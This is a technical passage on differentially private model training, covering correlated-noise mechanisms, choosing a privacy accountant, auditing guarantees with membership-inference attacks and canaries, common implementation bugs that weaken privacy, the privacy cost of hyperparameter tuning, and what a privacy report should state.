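Correlated noise makes this much less damaging. In plain gradient descent, the model after t steps depends on the running sum of the gradients. If each step adds independent noise of standard deviation σC, the noise in that sum grows as σC√t and reaches 100σC after 10,000 steps. But only the sums need to be accurate, so later noise can cancel part of the earlier noise.

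DP-FTRL, which Peter Kairouz and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a binary tree to limit the noise in running sums of gradients. It adds noise to the gradient sums for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, and builds every running sum from a few blocks. With 10,000 steps, a single participation affects at most 14 blocks, so the noise on each block has to be √14 × σC. Any running sum needs at most 13 blocks, so its noise is at most √(13 × 14) × σC, or about 13.5σC, compared with 100σC at the end of the run if the noise is independent at each step.

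Matrix mechanisms generalise tree aggregation. The running sums are A × G, where row t of G is the gradient sum at step t and A is a lower-triangular matrix of ones. The mechanism factors A into R × S and releases R(SG + Z), where the entries of Z are independent Gaussian noise. The released value equals the true running sums plus the correlated noise RZ. The designer chooses R and S to make RZ small for a given sensitivity of SG.

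The privacy calculation is then simple because the whole run is one Gaussian release. The exact formula applies with μ = 1/σ, but σ is now relative to the sensitivity of SG over the entire run, so it can't be compared directly with the σ of DP-SGD. The sensitivity depends on how often a person takes part and, because the noise links nearby steps, on how many steps separate those turns. The calculation therefore needs limits on both, like those that Daly and colleagues tracked for Gboard.

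Correlated noise can also be combined with random sampling. Ganesh notes that the privacy analysis of one such combination, a banded matrix mechanism with cyclic Poisson sampling, reduces to that of DP-SGD, so the truncation result applies to it too.

### Which accountant to use

The table gives the σ that the running case needs for ε = 1.26 at δ = 0.00001. Values marked "about" come from Gaussian approximations or limiting formulas and are suitable only for planning.

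| How the code draws batches | Valid accountant | σ | Typical change from Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, add-or-remove or zero-out | PLD | 3.12 | none |
| Poisson, replace-one | PLD with the replace-one pair | about 6.0 | roughly double |
| Poisson, at most 770 records | PLD, with the overflow probability added to δ | about 3.13 | under 1% more |
| Poisson, at most 650 records | Ganesh's mixture of two PLDs | about 3.2 | 4% more |
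| Fixed size, add-or-remove | PLD at σ/2 | 6.24 | exactly double |
| Fixed size, replace-one | Bok's Rényi bound or PLD, whichever is lower | about 6.8 | slightly more than double |
| Shuffling, zero-out | Gaussian formula at σ/√E | 30.2 | about ten times, for 100 passes |
| Random allocation, zero-out | Monte Carlo, or Feldman and Shenfeld's PLD | 3.12 | none at high noise, up to 9.6% less at low noise |
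| No random sampling, independent noise | Gaussian formula at σ/√k | 30.2 | about ten times, for 100 participations |
| No random sampling, correlated noise | Gaussian formula for the whole run | depends on the schedule | not comparable |

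## Testing a guarantee and reporting it

An accountant's ε holds only if the training code samples, clips and adds noise as the accounting requires. A privacy audit tests the code by attacking the trained models and measuring how often the attack succeeds.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

An (ε, δ) guarantee limits every membership inference attack. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which audits differential privacy libraries, states the limit in terms of the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR): TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

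ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ),

so any measured attack gives a lower bound on the ε that the code really provides. A bound above the claimed ε refutes the claim. A bound below it proves little, because a better attack might have done more damage.

1. Choose a record that training is likely to memorise, called a canary, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Train many models without the canary and many with it, using the same code and settings.
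3. Attack each model. A simple attack guesses that the canary was present if the model's error on it is below a threshold, which the auditor has chosen using other models.
4. Count the correct and false alarms, and replace the two observed rates with the least favourable values that a confidence interval allows.
5. Put those values into the formula.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the guarantee of a method that clips signals inside the network instead of whole gradients. The method's published code reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 0.00001, about 30 times better than earlier methods. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 standard digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus a mislabelled one with a checkerboard pattern in its corner. Their attack, which guessed whether a model had been trained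 on the extra digit, raised 174 false alarms and 4,922 correct ones. If ε were 0.21, an attack with 174 false alarms could raise at most about 216 correct ones.

The confidence interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion from a count. With confidence above 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the FPR is under 0.274% and the TPR is over 4.491%. The formula then gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.0449/0.00274) = 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

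The confidence interval matters more when the auditor trains fewer models. Suppose an auditor trains 500 models of each kind and gets one false positive and 25 true positives, roughly the same rates as before. The raw ratio suggests ε = 3.2. But at 99% confidence, the FPR could be as high as 1.48% and the TPR as low as 2.82%, so the lower bound on ε falls to 0.64. That still refutes the claimed ε of 0.21, and Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models, which take about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, would have been enough to do so.

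Sample size also limits how large an ε a test can show. With 1,000 models of each kind and 95% confidence, even an attack that makes no errors can't show an ε above 5.6.

### Using the shape of the noise

The formula above has to hold for any mechanism, including ones that leak only in very rare events, so it gives a weak lower bound on ε for DP-SGD. In the running case at σ = 3.12, the best possible attack has a TPR of 17.0% at an FPR of 10%. From this the formula gives ε ≥ 0.53, although the true value is 1.26.

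Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use the fact that the noise is Gaussian. They convert the two error rates into the parameter μ of a single Gaussian release,

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR),

and then convert μ into ε. The same attack gives μ = 1.28 − 0.95 = 0.33, which corresponds to the full 1.26. In a test without sampling, 1,000 observations were enough for a tight estimate this way, while the general formula needed 100 million.

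Their main audit gives the attacker everything that the accountant's analysis allows. The attacker sees every noisy update and inserts a gradient of length C that is nonzero for only one parameter. At each step, the attacker reads that parameter's noisy update. Because every step supplies an observation, two training runs are enough. An accountant then extends the bound for one step to the whole run. On CIFAR-10, the lower bounds were as follows.

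| ε from the accountant | General formula | Gaussian shape, Clopper–Pearson | Gaussian shape, Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

For an attacker with this access, better accounting could therefore lower ε only slightly. But the audit relies on an accountant to combine the steps, so it can miss mistakes in how the code samples records, as Nasr and colleagues point out.

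### Auditing with one training run

Training a large language model a thousand times to audit it is impractical. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) use many canaries in a single run and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor scores all the canaries, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest. If the algorithm is ε-private and δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). They prove that a high number of correct guesses is no more likely than it would be if the guesses were independent, so a surprisingly high number gives a lower bound on ε.

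With 5,000 canaries on CIFAR-10, the lower bounds on ε were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The canaries reduced accuracy at ε = 8 from 78% to 76%.

The bounds are loose even when the attack is ideal. In a simulation with plain Gaussian noise and a true ε of 4.38, the best bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. The analysis has to allow for an algorithm that, with a small probability, reveals many canaries at once. This allowance multiplies the effect of δ by 100 to 1,000, even though DP-SGD does not behave this way.

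Later audits have closed much of this gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) raised the bounds by up to three times in some settings with a stronger attack alone. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved the statistics instead. They use the mechanism's whole curve of error rates and account for the auditor releasing only the highest-scoring guesses. They report tight results for the sampled Gaussian mechanism.

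Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, do without guesses. They sum each canary's readings over all the steps, which gives nearly normal scores, and compare the scores of included canaries with those of excluded ones. When the theoretical ε is 8, their lower bound is 6.65. Even unlimited canaries would raise it only to about 7.5 at their settings, because summing loses the information about which steps each canary took part in. The method is valid only if the scores are normal and the ordinary records contribute nothing along the canaries' directions. Agrawal and colleagues checked both conditions in their runs.

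They also planted three errors in code with a claimed guarantee of ε = 8 and compared their audit with that of Steinke and colleagues and a 2025 method by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues. An audit detects an error if its lower bound on ε exceeds 8.

| Error in the code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
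| Noise set for half the clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

A loose audit can therefore pass code whose true ε is more than twice what its developers claim.

### When only the final model is released

Most developers publish the finished model but not the intermediate updates, and attacks that see only the finished model appear much weaker. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without it at a theoretical ε of 8. From the final models alone, they could show only ε ≥ 1.6 for their best CIFAR-10 network and could not show any privacy loss for a dataset of random images. Either the accountant overstates the privacy loss in this setting or the attacks are too weak to reveal all of it.

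For convex losses, the accountant does overstate it. Take a model with one parameter and a quadratic loss, where each gradient step multiplies the distance between two runs by a constant c between 0 and 1. Suppose the protected record adds C to the gradient sum at every step. After T steps, the two runs differ in proportion to 1 + c + … + c^(T−1), while the variance of the accumulated noise grows in proportion to 1 + c² + … + c^(2(T−1)). The final model is then as private as one Gaussian release with

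μ² = (1/σ²) × (1 + c)(1 − c^T) / ((1 − c)(1 + c^T)).

If an observer sees every step, μ² = T/σ². At c = 0.99, the final model alone never reveals more than 199 observed steps would, however long training lasts, because later steps shrink the record's early influence and add fresh noise.

Vitaly Feldman and colleagues introduced the general form of this argument, called privacy amplification by iteration, in 2018. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) sets out its conditions. If the loss is convex and smooth, a small enough learning rate keeps two runs from drifting apart, and strong convexity brings them closer. Under such conditions, the proven privacy loss rises and then levels off, according to *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026). These proofs don't cover neural networks, whose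 losses are not convex.

No such improvement is possible for general losses. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function that makes training store every intermediate model inside the final one. Attacks on the final model then extract as much information as the accountant's bound permits.

That loss function is artificial, but Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) found the same limit with a less contrived attack in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Their attacker fixes a sequence of gradients before training and sees only the final model. If every step includes a crafted gradient, the audit's ε matches the accountant's.

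In plain gradient descent, the final model is the starting point minus the learning rate times the sum of all the noisy updates. If only one record affects a parameter, the sum for that parameter contains the record's whole contribution. In the running case at σ = 3.12, the record contributes about 100C over the run and the noise has a standard deviation of 312C. This gives μ = 0.32 and ε of about 1.2, compared with the certified 1.26.

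When the crafted gradient enters only some of the steps, Cebere and colleagues match the accountant's ε if the batch is large compared with the noise and the attacker also designs the loss. With small batches, they find strong evidence that hiding the updates improves privacy, though less than in the convex case. Nobody has turned that evidence into a bound usable for setting σ, so for neural networks the accountant's ε remains the one to report even when only the final model is released.

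A low audit result is also easy to produce. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) add a filter that removes unusual records during training. The filter scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering and the proven ε doesn't change. The model loses little accuracy, and audits that insert images and see only the final model find an ε near 0. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered training really is more private than the theory predicts or the available audits have a blind spot. They caution that the audited figure is not a guarantee against future attacks.

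### Errors that audits find

The code that Tramèr and colleagues audited added noise that was too small by a factor of the batch size, 4,096. The training loss was an average over the batch, so each record's gradient was already divided by 4,096 before the code clipped it. The code then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again. If one record can move the batch gradient by at most s, a batch of B records can't produce a gradient longer than B × s. A one-line test of that limit would have caught the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other private-training codebases with very similar mistakes.

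Splitting a batch across devices can cause a related error. Suppose each of four devices adds the noise meant for the whole batch to its own average, and the code then averages the four results. The noise falls by a factor of √4, so σ = 3.12 becomes 1.56 and ε in the running case rises from 1.26 to about 3. The same error can occur with micro-batches, the pieces into which code splits a batch to save memory. If the code instead adds full noise to each piece and sums the pieces, the noise is too large, which lowers accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy. Using the Gaussian method, Nasr and colleagues detected that the noise was too small once the true ε reached 1.57, against a claimed 1.27. Earlier audits still missed the error when the true ε was 2.17.

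Clipping after averaging is the worst of these errors. One record with an enormous gradient can reverse the direction of the average, so the sensitivity is up to 2C instead of C divided by the batch size. Nasr and colleagues showed that ε exceeded 35 for an implementation with a claimed ε of 1.27. Earlier audits also detected the error, but their lower bounds on ε were below 10, which might suggest that some protection remained.

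Mistakes in random seeding can also break a guarantee. An official example for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, once reused a seed for the noise on different groups of parameters. If two groups receive identical noise, subtracting one group's noisy values from the other's cancels the noise. Nasr and colleagues tested a similar fault, in which there were only 100 possible noise vectors. The Gaussian method detected it, but audits based on the general formula did not.

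### Errors that audits miss

Code written for ordinary training often divides the noisy sum by the number of records actually drawn instead of the expected number qN. This also rescales the noise, and in a large model an observer can estimate the divisor from the noise. Going from 600 records to 601 changes the noise's standard deviation by 0.17%, and a million parameters are enough to estimate it to within 0.07%. The accountant's proof assumes the observer knows which other records were drawn, and such an observer could often tell from the noise alone whether the remaining record was included. In practice, the random number of other records hides most of this effect, so the extra privacy loss is probably small, but the reported ε is no longer proven. An audit that measures only the component along a canary's gradient would hardly detect the problem.

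Floating-point arithmetic can break the guarantee whatever σ is. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, and some of them may be possible values of the noisy sum only if the record is present. Ilya Mironov demonstrated an attack of this kind on Laplace noise in 2012. The attack requires the exact bits of the output, which audits based on losses or dot products don't examine. Discrete noise, such as the discrete Gaussian of Canonne and colleagues, avoids the problem.

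The accounting can be wrong even when the training code is correct. Lebeda and colleagues warn against two such mistakes. One is composing only the direction that is worse for a single step, as discussed earlier under privacy loss distributions. The other is using a Poisson accountant for fixed-size batches. They give realistic settings in which ε is about 1 with Poisson sampling but more than 10 with fixed-size batches. An ordinary audit is unlikely to reveal this difference, because it appears only when the other records' gradients oppose the canary's. Rerunning the accountant for the correct sampler does reveal it. Reporting a Poisson ε for shuffled batches is the same kind of mistake.

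### The cost of tuning

Tuning is easy to overlook because the code for the final run doesn't show it. Suppose someone trains ten models on the private data at σ = 4, each with a different learning rate, and publishes the most accurate. A Rényi accountant gives ε = 1.04 for one run, but all ten runs used the private data, and their results determined which model was published. Treating the ten runs as one run of 100,000 steps gives a valid ε of 3.7, which would hold even if all ten models were published.

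The privacy loss can be lower if only the best model is released. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar showed in 2019 that when each run is ε-private with δ = 0, releasing only the best of a random number of runs is 3ε-private, whatever the average number of runs. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke extended this to Rényi accounting in 2021 and brought the factor close to 2. For an average of ten runs, their formula gives ε of about 1.8 in this example. The number of runs has to come from a fixed distribution, so the result doesn't cover someone who keeps trying until a model looks good. Tuning on public data adds nothing to ε.

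### What a report has to state

Anyone can recompute ε from a short list of settings. The last column shows what can go wrong if a reader has to guess one of them, using the running case or an earlier example.

| Item | Running case | If the report omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of protection | one training example | ε = 2 per example became 40 for a user with 20 examples |
| Neighbouring relation | add-or-remove | replace-one gives about 2.6 instead of 1.26 |
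| How the code draws batches | Poisson, no maximum size | the simplest valid bound for shuffled batches is about 18 |
| Sampling rate q and steps T | 0.01 and 10,000 | nobody can check ε |
| Noise multiplier σ | 3.12 | nobody can check ε |
| δ | 0.00001 | ε has no meaning without it |
| Accountant and version | PLD, both directions, with the grid error | at σ = 4, valid methods range from 0.95 to 1.26 |

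A report should also give the number of tuning runs that used the private data and explain how the accounting covers them. If the sampler caps the batch size, the reader needs the cap and the dataset size. The accountant's numerical settings matter especially for old results, since a list of orders that stops too early can inflate the reported ε.

### One pair, one Gaussian parameter or the whole curve

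A correct (ε, δ) pair is only one point on a curve, and for DP-SGD it overstates how well an attack can do at ordinary error rates (see the section on calibration). In 2025 Juan Felipe Gomez, Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues proposed reporting the Gaussian parameter μ instead, or the full curve where μ fits badly. They found that μ fitted the curves of large private image classifiers and of the 2020 US census release very closely.

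The proposal uses a single number, μ, so nobody has to reconcile two values of ε at different values of δ. Independent releases are easy to combine because their μ² values add. The value of μ also translates directly into attack success.

The main objection to reporting μ is that a sampled run is not exactly Gaussian, and the fit is worst for rare outcomes. For the run with σ = 0.8, q = 0.001 and 10,000 steps that Lebeda and colleagues tabulate, the true ε corresponds to a μ of 0.22 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 0.23 at 10⁻⁶ and 0.25 at 10⁻⁷. A μ that covered every δ could not reflect any privacy gain from sampling, the same problem that rules out the plain Gaussian filter for DP-SGD. A report should therefore state the smallest δ for which its μ holds, and compute μ with a numerical accountant rather than the limit formula. Mechanisms that fail outright with a small fixed probability have no finite μ.

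The full curve has none of these defects. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* notes that every (ε, δ) pair follows from it, as do the other common measures of privacy. But few readers can compare two curves at a glance, and policies and most published results use ε. A developer can include both in a report by giving σ, q, T and the sampler, which determine the curve, along with an (ε, δ) pair for comparison with earlier work. Adding μ, with its range, shows how well an attack could do.
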